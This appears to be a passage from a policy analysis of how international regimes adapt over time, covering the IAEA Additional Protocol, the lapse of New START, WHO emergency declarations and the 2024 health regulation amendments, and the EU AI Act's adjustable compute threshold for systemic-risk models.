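The NPT's biggest adaptation happened outside its text. Article III requires non-nuclear members to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. In practice, inspectors checked the material and sites that a government had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they found that Iraq, a party to the treaty, had built a large secret nuclear programme. *The IAEA Additional Protocol* (Hirsch 2004) reports that Iraq had tried three ways of enriching uranium and had put undeclared installations at its Tuwaitha research centre, near a reactor that inspectors visited. Estimates before the war had put Iraq at least four or five years from having enough material for a bomb. After the war, David Kay, a senior inspector, testified that it had been 12 to 18 months away.

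The IAEA's *Additional Protocol* explains that inspectors could start using satellite images and environmental sampling, which can reveal traces of undisclosed work, under existing agreements. Other measures went beyond those agreements and needed a new legal text. The Board approved the model for that text, the Additional Protocol, in May 1997, about six years after the discoveries in Iraq.

States that accept the Protocol have to declare much more. They must describe every building on a nuclear site, report on uranium mines, and list factories that make key equipment such as centrifuge parts, even if no nuclear material is present. Inspectors can check whether a declaration is complete as well as accurate. Under the Protocol, inspectors at Tuwaitha could have asked to enter the neighbouring buildings. Inspectors may also take environmental samples at undeclared locations to resolve a question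 about the declaration.

The Protocol does not allow surprise inspections anywhere at any time. If a state cannot give access to an undeclared location, it must try to satisfy the inspectors at a nearby place or by other means. The state may cover equipment to protect trade secrets, as long as the inspectors can still do their job. Hirsch judges that the Protocol makes a secret programme more expensive and much more likely to be caught, but not impossible.

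Industrial countries were wary of the costs. Belgium, Canada, Germany, Japan and Spain opposed American efforts to strengthen the draft, partly because the new duties would not apply to the United States, which the NPT exempts from full inspections. President Clinton broke the deadlock by promising to apply the measures at home as far as possible. The 1967 definition had made even this technical reform harder to agree on, because the states that would bear its costs suspected that their American competitors would not.

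Governments also kept the Protocol voluntary. NTI notes that some participants in the negotiations saw it as voluntary, as did both IAEA directors general of the period. The 2010 review conference confirmed that accepting the Protocol is each state's sovereign decision. According to Hiroshima for Peace, Brazil opposes making it the standard for safeguards because it does not want voluntary measures to become legal obligations. Brazil has a fair point, since non-nuclear states accepted one set of inspections in the treaty and the nuclear-weapon states have been slow to meet their own obligations under it.

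Most countries have still adopted a Protocol voluntarily, though slowly. Protocols were in force in 106 states in March 2011. By June 2026, 140 states had both a full safeguards agreement and a Protocol in force, according to *IAEA6月理事会(議題5(c) 2025年保障措置実施報告(SIR))ステートメント* (2026), a statement by Japan's Mission in Vienna. At the end of 2024, 47 states had only the safeguards agreement, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*.

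After a country joins, the IAEA still has to evaluate whether all of the country's nuclear material is in peaceful use. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) notes that the IAEA had reached the "broader conclusion" that it is for 75 states, and was still evaluating another 63 that had both agreements in force.

A state that has not ratified the Protocol can also stop applying it. Iran applied it provisionally under the 2015 nuclear deal. After the United States left the deal, Iran told the IAEA that it would stop on 23 February 2021, according to a timeline from KVIA, an American television station. By 2025 the inspectors could not verify even the highly enriched uranium that Iran had already declared. Iran's original safeguards agreement covers that material, and the European Union insists that Iran has no right to suspend the agreement.

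### New START and the weapons it missed

New START entered into force on 5 February 2011. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. A Bilateral Consultative Commission handled disputes and could change technical procedures without amending the treaty if the changes did not affect either side's substantive rights.

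The inspections mattered because satellite images show missile silos but not how many warheads each missile carries. If a country has 100 missiles that can hold three warheads each but carry only one, it can add 200 warheads without building anything new. Under New START, inspectors could pick a missile and count its warheads.

The drafters also expected new technology. If either side believed that a new kind of strategic weapon was emerging, Article V gave it the right to raise the matter in the commission. The other side had to discuss it but did not have to accept limits or delay deployment during the talks.

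In March 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented several new weapons that tested this arrangement.

| Weapon | Description | Did New START limit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sarmat | Heavy intercontinental ballistic missile | Yes, as a new type in an existing category |
| Avangard | Manoeuvring glide vehicle carried by an intercontinental missile | Yes, because the treaty counted the missile and its warhead |
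| Kinzhal | Shorter-range ballistic missile launched from a fighter aircraft | No |
| Burevestnik | Nuclear-powered cruise missile launched from the ground | No |
| Poseidon | Nuclear-powered torpedo | No |

Russia showed Avangard to American inspectors in 2019, before deploying it. Russia argued that the treaty did not apply to its nuclear-powered weapons, and the two governments never agreed to limit them. The treaty adapted well to new versions of familiar weapons, but it left new kinds of weapons to negotiations that either side could refuse.

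### How New START ended

The treaty nearly lapsed at its first expiry date in 2021. The first Trump administration wanted a broader deal that would cover more Russian warheads and eventually China. Talks on a short extension failed in late 2020, mainly over how to verify a freeze on warheads. After President Biden took office, and two days before the treaty was due to expire, the two sides extended it for the full five years without changing its terms.

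Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed. In November 2022 the Biden administration was trying to revive talks, and Lewis and Stein (2022) asked in *New New START or New Finish?* how inspectors could work during a conventional war in Ukraine. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 but said it would stay within the numerical limits.

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to those limits for a year after the treaty expired, if the United States did the same. The two governments did not formally agree to this, and New START lapsed on 5 February 2026. Two days later, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked.

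Those six months produced no new treaty. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported in August that Washington had turned down the Russian offer because it wanted an improved agreement that included China. A source told the newspaper that no dialogue was taking place. Mamrov's *Гатилов* (2026), a report for Russian state media, said that Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, had complained that the United States was ready to return stored warheads to its missiles and refit some aircraft to carry nuclear weapons. Moscow has an interest in blaming Washington, and its own suspension had already weakened the treaty.

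In late September the Kremlin said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). In November Putin, Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik. They also repeated the old formula that nobody can win a nuclear war. For now no treaty limits the long-range arsenals of the US and Russia, and neither country has the right to inspect the other's.

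### Does an end date help?

An approaching deadline has sometimes produced a better agreement. The expiry of START I in December 2009 gave both governments a reason to negotiate a successor with lower limits, New START, which they signed four months later. Inspections still stopped for 14 months until New START entered into force, but relations were good enough that the gap did little harm. The NPT's deadline also led to new promises in 1995, although governments kept only some of them.

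The later deadlines worked less well. Negotiators extended New START in 2021 without improving it, and it expired in 2026. The United States had reasons to negotiate a further agreement, because China's arsenal was growing quickly and the treaty did not cover Russia's new nuclear-powered weapons. But giving up the existing limits did not require Russia or China to offer anything in return. Deadlines also do the most damage when relations are bad, because governments are then least able to agree on a replacement and most in need of limits.

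Permanent treaties can end too. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 had no end date, and the United States withdrew in 2002 because it wanted to build missile defences. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of violating it. Both still lasted about 30 years, compared with 15 each for START I and New START. This comparison of four treaties on different weapons is not conclusive, but it suggests that governments find it easier to let a treaty expire than to withdraw from one.

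The voting rule probably matters as much as the term. In 1995 a majority could extend the NPT and every option kept it in force, so the parties could bargain with little risk of losing it. New START needed the consent of both sides to continue, so either could end it by doing nothing. Two rivals can't use majority voting, but they could agree in advance that the limits and inspections will continue for two years past the end date unless one of them gives formal notice. Putin's offer was similar, but it left out inspections, came four months before the deadline, and needed an American reply.

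## How the International Health Regulations declare emergencies and change

The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, administers the International Health Regulations (IHR), the main disease treaty, which has 197 parties. A government that does nothing becomes bound by each change to the Regulations, whereas inaction let New START lapse. The Regulations also let the WHO's Director-General declare an international emergency within days of learning about an outbreak.

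### From six diseases to any dangerous event

The first version of the Regulations, in 1969, covered six diseases. Amendments in 1973 and 1981 cut the list to cholera, yellow fever and plague, according to PAHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), a release from the WHO's office for the Americas. In a simple case of drift, the list included neither Ebola, which scientists identified in 1976, nor AIDS, which they identified in the early 1980s.

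In 1995 the WHO's members asked for a substantial revision of the Regulations, citing the growth of travel and trade and the emergence of new diseases. They did not adopt the new Regulations until May 2005, after SARS, a severe pneumonia, had spread from southern China to more than two dozen countries in 2002 and 2003 and killed nearly 800 people. Chinese officials had kept the early outbreak quiet for months, and the old Regulations did not oblige them to report it because SARS was not on the list of diseases that countries had to report.

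The 2005 text defines a disease as any illness, "irrespective of origin or source", that could significantly harm people, so it covers chemical leaks and radiation accidents as well as unknown viruses. Like the purpose-based bans on biological and chemical weapons, it doesn't need updating when a new threat appears, but somebody has to judge whether each event is serious enough.

### The four-question test

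The Regulations give that first judgement to national officials, who must assess reports of urgent events within 48 hours. They ask whether the event has a serious impact on public health, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk of international spread, and whether there is a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours. The test is deliberately easy to meet, and 11 of the 16 possible sets of answers require notification.

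The regulations still include short lists of specific diseases alongside the test. Governments must report even a single case of smallpox, SARS, polio caused by wild virus or a new subtype of human influenza. They must always apply the four questions to certain other diseases, including Ebola.

An outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in May 2026 shows how the test works. The cause was Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the better-known Ebola virus. The table applies the test's questions to facts from WHO's statement declaring the emergency, *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), and from the Associated Press's account of the virus's history (2026).

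| Question | Evidence in mid-May 2026 | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Serious impact? | 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths in one province, with health workers among the dead | Yes |
| Unusual or unexpected? | Only two earlier outbreaks known, in 2007–08 and 2012, and no approved vaccine or treatment | Yes |
| Risk of international spread? | Two confirmed cases in Kampala, Uganda, in people who had travelled from Congo | Yes |
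| Risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Heavy cross-border movement, and a disease that has led countries to close borders before | Probably yes |

Officials could have answered the first two questions before they knew which virus it was. Investigators went to the area after four health workers died within four days, WHO Africa reports, and a laboratory in Kinshasa identified the virus on 15 May. An unexplained cluster like that is serious and unusual whatever its cause. But the test works only once someone notices the cluster, and the virus had already been spreading undetected for some time.

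### Who declares an emergency

After a notification, the Director-General of the World Health Organization can declare a public health emergency of international concern. The Regulations define this as an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through the spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. The Director-General must consult the country where the outbreak is happening, but it has no veto. He also takes advice from an Emergency Committee, a group of outside experts he convenes for each event, but the advice is not binding.

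WHO Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared the emergency on 17 May 2026, two days after the laboratory result. He convened the committee on 19 May, and it agreed with him. No Director-General had previously declared an emergency before convening a committee, according to his remarks published by WHO (2026). The Regulations already allowed this when the affected governments agree, as Congo and Uganda did, so he needed no amendment to act faster.

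A declaration has modest legal effects. The Director-General issues temporary recommendations, which the Regulations define as non-binding advice. They expire after three months unless he extends them. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) lists the recommendations for this outbreak. Congo and Uganda were to trace the contacts of every confirmed case for 21 days and screen departing travellers. Other countries were advised not to suspend flights or turn travellers away, and all parties were to report every quarter on what they had done.

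Governments can ignore the WHO's advice on travel. Article 43 of the Regulations lets them impose stricter measures than the WHO recommends if they explain their scientific reasons, and there is no penalty for a poor explanation. In November 2021 South African scientists reported the omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus, and within days dozens of countries restricted flights from southern Africa. Governments that expect similar restrictions have a reason to delay reporting an outbreak.

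A declaration also releases little money by itself. Tedros approved another $3.4 million from the WHO's emergency fund in May 2026, which brought the total to $3.9 million. The main use of a declaration is to persuade donors and governments to act, and the Associated Press describes the response to past declarations as mixed. After the WHO declared an emergency over mpox in Africa in 2024, experts said the declaration did little to get tests, medicines and vaccines to the affected countries quickly.

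### Late alarms and weak ones

The WHO has taken very different amounts of time to declare emergencies.

| Outbreak | Officials announced it | Emergency declared | Deaths reported by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola, West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | Nearly 1,000 |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 170 |
| Ebola (Bundibugyo), Congo and Uganda | 15 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | About 80 suspected |

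In August 2014 the Emergency Committee unanimously judged that West Africa's Ebola epidemic met the conditions for declaring an international emergency. It cited the deadliness of the virus, intense transmission in communities and hospitals, and the weak health systems of the affected countries and their neighbours. All of this had been visible for weeks, and Doctors Without Borders had warned in June that the epidemic was out of control. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000 people. An independent panel that reviewed the WHO's response in 2015 criticised the delay.

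The committee on COVID-19 first met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and could not agree on whether to recommend declaring an emergency. By 30 January there were 82 confirmed cases in 18 countries outside China, some of them caught locally. The committee now favoured a declaration, and Tedros made one the same day. He said his main reason was the spread outside China, and he was most worried about countries with weaker health systems. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the world's handling of COVID-19, later concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for a declaration by 22 January.

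Those eight days probably mattered less than the weeks that followed. The panel called February 2020 a lost month because many governments waited to see what would happen. Some did not act on the highest alert available under the Regulations and responded only after 11 March, when Tedros described COVID-19 as a pandemic, a word that had no legal meaning in the Regulations at the time.

A yes-or-no declaration also makes the committee cautious. During an earlier Ebola epidemic in eastern Congo, the committee declined three times to recommend a declaration before it agreed in July 2019. After the June meeting, the acting chair said that a declaration would gain little and might bring travel restrictions that hurt the region's economy. The criteria concern the disease and its spread, but the committee also considered how other governments would react. The 2015 panel had suggested an intermediate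 level of alert, which might have let the WHO warn the world earlier with less economic harm.

The 2026 Ebola outbreak suggests that declaring an emergency quickly is not enough to contain an epidemic. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 11,613 confirmed cases, including 5,678 deaths, by 17 November, even though the declaration came two days after the laboratory result. WHO calls insecurity the greatest obstacle to expanding the response. Of the 720 deaths reported in the last three weeks of that period, 452 happened outside treatment centres, which suggests that health workers were still finding many patients too late. A slower declaration might have led to a larger epidemic, but a fast one could not supply a vaccine or make the roads safe.

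### Changing the rules by silence

Under the WHO's constitution, the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of its members, can adopt regulations that bind every member except those that object in time. After the Assembly adopts an amendment, the Director-General notifies governments, and the period for objecting begins. A government can then reject the amendment and stay under the old text, or enter a reservation to part of it. If it does neither, the amendment binds it on the date of entry into force. A state that cannot adjust its domestic arrangements by then can declare this and take up to another year to finish.

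Originally, governments had 18 months from notification to reject an amendment, and it took effect 24 months after notification. In May 2022 the Assembly cut these periods to 10 and 12 months for future amendments. This change was subject to the old timetable, so it came into force only on 31 May 2024.

Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia rejected the shorter deadlines and so kept the longer ones. Most countries had until 19 July 2025 to reject the next amendments, but these four had until 19 March 2026, according to the formal notice from WHO (2024).

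### The amendments of 2024

The United States began the process in January 2022 by proposing a broad package of amendments to repair weaknesses that COVID-19 had exposed. That May, the Assembly agreed only on the shorter deadlines, but it opened a general revision, and governments submitted more than 300 proposals. The talks nearly collapsed over money, access to medical products and compliance. On 1 June 2024, the last day of that year's Assembly, the members adopted a much smaller package by consensus.

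The best-known change is a new top level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". The Council of the EU reproduces the definition in a version of the text marked to show the changes. An event qualifies if it is already an international emergency, a communicable disease causes it, and it meets four further conditions:

1. It has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
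2. It is exceeding the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
3. It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
4. It requires rapid, equitable and better coordinated international action across governments and societies.

Because the new definition includes the words "at high risk", the Director-General can act before hospitals are full. Health Policy Watch's *The world has won new regulations to protect against pandemics finally passed* reported that Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand who co-chaired the Independent Panel, welcomed the definition. But the new level is above the old one, so it can't produce an earlier warning. Governments rejected a proposal for an "early action alert" covering events that fall short of an international emergency. In May 2026 Tedros said that the Ebola outbreak did not belong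 in the new category.

Most of the other changes are administrative or cautiously worded. Each state must name a national authority to coordinate its work under the Regulations. The WHO must help countries get fair access to vaccines, tests and medicines during an emergency, but states' duties to assist depend on their own laws and resources. Developing countries wanted a new fund but got a "coordinating financial mechanism" to help them find existing money. A new committee of states will discuss how well the rules are working, though the United States and the European Union had wanted something closer to a compliance body. The Director-General's only new role on travel restrictions is to act as a go-between when states disagree.

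*Post pandemic reform discussions in international health law* (2024) argues that COVID-19 revealed weaknesses that SARS had already exposed in 2003. Two of the most important largely remain under the new text, because governments can still report late or close their borders against advice without penalty. The NUS Centre for International Law (2024), in Singapore, was more hopeful that the changes could gradually improve countries' ability to detect and handle outbreaks, but thought it was too early to know.

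The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025, less than 16 months after adoption. The whole process, starting from the American proposal, took about three years and eight months, most of it spent on negotiation. An opt-out procedure shortens the wait for consent after governments agree on a text, but it does little to help them reach agreement.

### The states that said no

Eleven states rejected the 2024 amendments: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. Seven of them intended to accept the amendments later, but rejected them because ten months was too short to get the parliamentary approval they needed for new international obligations. Five of the eleven belong to the European Union, which had backed acceptance in a May 2025 decision.

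Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States objected mainly on political grounds. The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline. *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), a release from the US health department (HHS), claimed that the amendments would let the WHO order lockdowns. In the accompanying statement, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the terms "vague and broad", complained of too little public input, and said that the amendments failed to protect the WHO from political influence, especially China's. They also said that the changes would compel countries to adopt digital health documents.

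The Regulations contradict two of these claims. The WHO's emergency recommendations remain non-binding, as they were before 2024, so it cannot order a lockdown. The amended rules on health documents allow paper as well as digital versions. The complaint about vagueness is fairer, since "equity and solidarity", now a guiding principle of the Regulations, could mean many things.

The American position had also reversed within about a year. The Congressional Research Service's *International Health Regulations Amendments* records that in June 2024 the State Department said the amendments maintained "full respect for sovereignty of individual states". The government had changed since then, but the text of the amendments and the evidence about pandemics had not.

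The rejections left three versions of the Regulations in force at once. WHO's *Update from the World Health Organization*, written after Palestine joined in December 2025, counted 184 parties under the newest text. Germany had accepted it by then. Nine states were under the 2022 version and four under the 2014 version. The newest text was due to take effect in September 2026 for those of the four that had not rejected it. If the Director-General declares a pandemic emergency, some governments will be able to say they never agreed to that category.

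### A second treaty that needs ratification

The WHO's members negotiated the Pandemic Agreement alongside the amendments and adopted it on 20 May 2025. It covers prevention, research, manufacturing and the supply of medical products in more detail than the Regulations do. It is an ordinary treaty, so it binds only the states that ratify it, and it needs 60 ratifications to enter into force.

No state can ratify the Pandemic Agreement yet. The members left one subject, Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS), to an annex, and the agreement cannot open for signature until the Assembly adopts it. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) describes the intended exchange, in which countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens in return for rapid and fair access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that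 companies develop from them.

The bargain responds to a grievance that Indonesia raised in 2007, when it stopped sending bird flu samples to the WHO's laboratories because companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Under the main text of the agreement, participating manufacturers would make 20 per cent of their vaccine production available for the WHO to distribute during a pandemic emergency, and would donate at least half of that share. The annex has to settle the conditions, including which laboratories and databases may hold the material and what their users owe.

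Declaring a pandemic emergency under the Regulations would then set off duties under the agreement, which would give the Director-General's declaration much more force. Companies and the governments that host them would also have a financial interest in the timing of each declaration.

Negotiators missed the May 2026 Assembly deadline for finishing the annex, and the new target is May 2027. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), an account for the advocacy group Third World Network, reports that the September session ended without consensus on several basic points, including the meaning of "pathogen with pandemic potential". The draft covered any pathogen capable of sustained human transmission and of causing a pandemic emergency, and delegates were still discussing whether to add a non-exhaustive list and whether to exclude influenza. Some delegations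 saw no reason to rush, given the stakes.

Others worried about delay. That month, one of the architects of the original agreement warned against losing momentum (Health Policy Watch, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, 2026). In early November Anne-Claire Amprou, the French ambassador who had helped lead the negotiation of the main text, returned to help lead the talks on the annex (Cullinan, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, 2026). After two more weeks of negotiation, the Brazilian ambassador Tovar da Silva Nunes reported considerable progress on both access and benefits (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026).

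Even if the Assembly adopts the annex in May 2027, countries will have waited two years to sign the Pandemic Agreement, while the amendments to the Regulations bound most of the world in less than 16 months. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of the opt-out procedure, because the Agreement is delayed by a disagreement over vaccines and data that a different rule on consent would not resolve. The amendments also took effect quickly partly because negotiators had dropped or softened the most expensive demands.

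### Speed and consent

Critics argue that the procedure lets international officials and diplomats make law without a domestic vote. A country can be bound because its government missed the deadline to reject a change, or because its parliament never heard of the deadline. Critics are also suspicious of the power to declare emergencies, since one person exercises it under broad criteria. If enough people come to see the system as an imposition, it could lose members and money, and governments could become less willing to report outbreaks or follow advice.

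The United States, long the WHO's largest donor, left the organization on 22 January 2026. This is weaker evidence against the opt-out procedure than it looks, because Rubio and Kennedy (2026), in *Joint Statement*, attributed the withdrawal to the WHO's failures during the COVID-19 pandemic, and President Trump had ordered it on his first day in office, six months before the government rejected the amendments. The procedure also preserved one connection, since the WHO still lists the United States as a party to the Regulations under the text it had accepted before.

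Defenders reply that the amendments take nothing from national governments. The South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries, says they give the WHO no new powers and that the real difficulty will be putting them into practice. Any state can refuse a change, as eleven did, and nobody can penalise it for doing so. Defenders can also point out that waiting for every parliament to ratify a rule carries its own risk, because a virus can spread between countries that have ratified it and countries that have not.

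The defenders are right about the WHO's powers, since it cannot close schools or open borders. Their answer on consent is less convincing. Seven of the eleven refusals came from governments that mostly wanted the amendments but needed more time, so the shorter deadline produced some of the division it was meant to avoid. By contrast, in 2014 the Assembly made a narrower change under the old timetable, to how long a yellow fever vaccination certificate stays valid, and it took effect for every party in July 2016. The Assembly could keep the ten-month deadline for such technical changes and give governments 18 months when a change creates duties that parliaments must approve.

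## The EU AI Act and a threshold the Commission can change

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts extra duties on the developers of general-purpose AI models (models that can do many different tasks, such as those behind chatbots) if the models pose "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses such a risk. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can change this compute threshold, and the change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects within a few months. Silence also counts as consent to changes in the International Health Regulations. So far the Commission appears to have left the threshold alone, while Parliament and the Council have amended other parts of the Act through full legislation.

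### Why the Act counts computation

The Commission's original 2021 proposal regulated AI mainly by use, with strict rules for uses such as screening job applicants. It had no compute threshold. The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) explains that lawmakers added a separate regime for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations. A model that can write essays and answer questions about viruses has no single use to regulate, so lawmakers needed another way to identify the dangerous ones.

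Under Article 51, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models. These capabilities are difficult to test for, and most testing has to wait until the model exists. Training computation is easier to measure, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. For most language models, it is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) multiplied by the number of tokens (fragments of text) used in training. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost four times the threshold.

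Computation is also a reasonable guide to a model's ability, since models trained with more of it tend to score better on tests. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends counting only the main training run, because regulators would otherwise have to measure again after every round of fine-tuning. The EU instead counts all the computation used for training.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Notice can be due before training is complete, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a summary of the Commission's guidelines by the law firm Orrick. The provider must then test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to the market, and fine providers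 up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

The 10^25 FLOP threshold was based more on the models of the time than on any known level of danger. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. The threshold was therefore about half the training compute of that year's best-known model.

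### More models above the line

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that it believes are below that level but cannot rule out. Its list stops at models from mid-2025, so the current number is higher. Many entries are uncertain because developers often don't publish their training compute, in which case Epoch estimates it from test scores. When Epoch tried this method on models with known figures, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 1.5 × 10^25 for the Chinese model Qwen 2.5 72B, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which would have wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold. A regulator therefore depends heavily on what developers report.

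Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* and Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, both from 2025, forecast how fast the group will grow. Epoch AI's forecast covers notable models, such as those that are highly cited or state of the art.

| Forecast | Threshold (FLOP) | Date | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 | End of 2028 | 165 | 103–306 |
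| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 | End of 2028 | 81 | 45–148 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | About 30 | 10–80 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2030 | 235 | 61–528 |

Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90 per cent confidence intervals, while Epoch's come from a pessimistic and an optimistic scenario for investment in AI. The two forecasts agree fairly well. If the number of models grew steadily between Epoch's central estimates, about 120 would be above 10^26 at the end of 2028, which is within Kumar and Manning's range. Epoch counts a model and its fine-tuned versions as one, so a regulator that treated each version separately would have more to supervise.

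The numbers grow because developers keep training larger models. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, if a threshold matches the frontier when it is set, frontier models will use 25 times that much computation two years later. xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch estimated to have used more than 10^26 floating-point operations. Epoch's estimate for the company's next model, Grok 4, is about 5 × 10^26, fifty times the EU's threshold.

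### Capable models below it

Other developments, such as better algorithms that need less computation for the same ability, let capable models stay under the threshold. The law in the earlier example of drift lost its force in this way.

A developer can also start from a model someone else has trained. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 commentary from the think tank Center for Data Innovation, lists several ways to do this, including distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one, and pruning, which removes parts of a model. The smaller model keeps much of the larger one's ability at a fraction of the cost.

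The Commission's guidelines deal with part of this problem. Small variants of a large general-purpose model still count as general-purpose models, though that alone doesn't make them a systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). A company that modifies another company's model can become a provider itself, with duties limited to the modification. The guidelines suggest treating it as one if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used in the original training. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the modification would have to use more than 10^25 FLOP, but changes that use much less can alter what a model will do.

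Developers have also shifted computation from training to use. Reasoning models do extra computation before they answer, and the Act's threshold does not count it, although it accounts for part of their ability. Epoch judges that OpenAI's small reasoning models o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini were probably all below the 10^25 threshold. A small model that takes longer over each answer can match a larger one that answers at once, but it may avoid the extra duties that the larger one faces.

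### Up or down?

The threshold is thus too low in one sense and too high in another, so whether the Commission should raise or lower it depends on what it is supposed to track.

If the aim is to cover only the few most advanced models of the day, the threshold has to rise as those models advance. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities supports this reading, because it compares a model with the most advanced ones. But the threshold has to fall as algorithms improve if the aim is to cover every model able to do a certain amount of harm. A model that could help someone make a pathogen in 2023 does not become safer by 2026 just because better models exist.

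These aims can require very different thresholds. Suppose that 10^25 was right for both in 2023, that the computation used by frontier models grows fivefold a year, and that the computation needed for a given ability halves each year. By 2026, a threshold that follows the frontier should be 1.25 × 10^27, while one that follows a fixed level of ability should be 1.25 × 10^24, a thousand times lower. An official who is told only that the threshold is out of date therefore doesn't know whether to raise or lower it.

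Raising the threshold tenfold to 10^26 FLOP, the figure in California's law, would cut the number of models covered at the end of 2028 by only about half, on Kumar and Manning's central estimates. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, that growth would offset the increase in about 17 months.

### How the Commission can change the threshold

Under Article 51(3), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Commission "shall" update the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. It does this through a delegated act. It consults experts from the member states, adopts the change, and notifies Parliament and the Council, which then have three months to object. Either can extend this to six months. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object and the Council needs a qualified majority,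 so a few governments can't block a change. The procedure resembles an ozone adjustment more than an amendment to the health regulations, because governments can't opt out of the change either.

Parliament and the Council gave the Commission the power to change the threshold for five years from 1 August 2024. The power renews automatically unless one of them objects, and either can revoke it at any time.

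The Act says the Commission "shall" amend the threshold "when necessary", which leaves the Commission to judge when the duty applies. The Act sets no date for deciding and no measurable trigger, such as a maximum number of models above the threshold. By contrast, the Montreal Protocol requires its parties to assess its control measures at least every four years.

### Decisions about single models

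The Commission can correct individual cases without changing the threshold. It may designate a model below 10^25 as a systemic risk if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include the model's size, its performance on tests and its number of users. The Commission can change these criteria by delegated act too. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study in a series for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes a way to measure how widely people use a model. It argues that some risks, such as those from biased answers, depend on this reach.

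The European Commission has recruited 60 independent experts for a scientific panel that can prompt a designation. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that under Article 90 the panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. Members can also evaluate models. An alert lets the experts raise a danger without waiting for a scheduled review, but the Commission decides whether to act on it.

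A company whose model is above the threshold may argue that the model's capabilities do not make it a systemic risk, and the Commission accepts or rejects the argument. This process can exempt models that the threshold wrongly includes, such as those that used a great deal of computation inefficiently or were trained for a narrow purpose.

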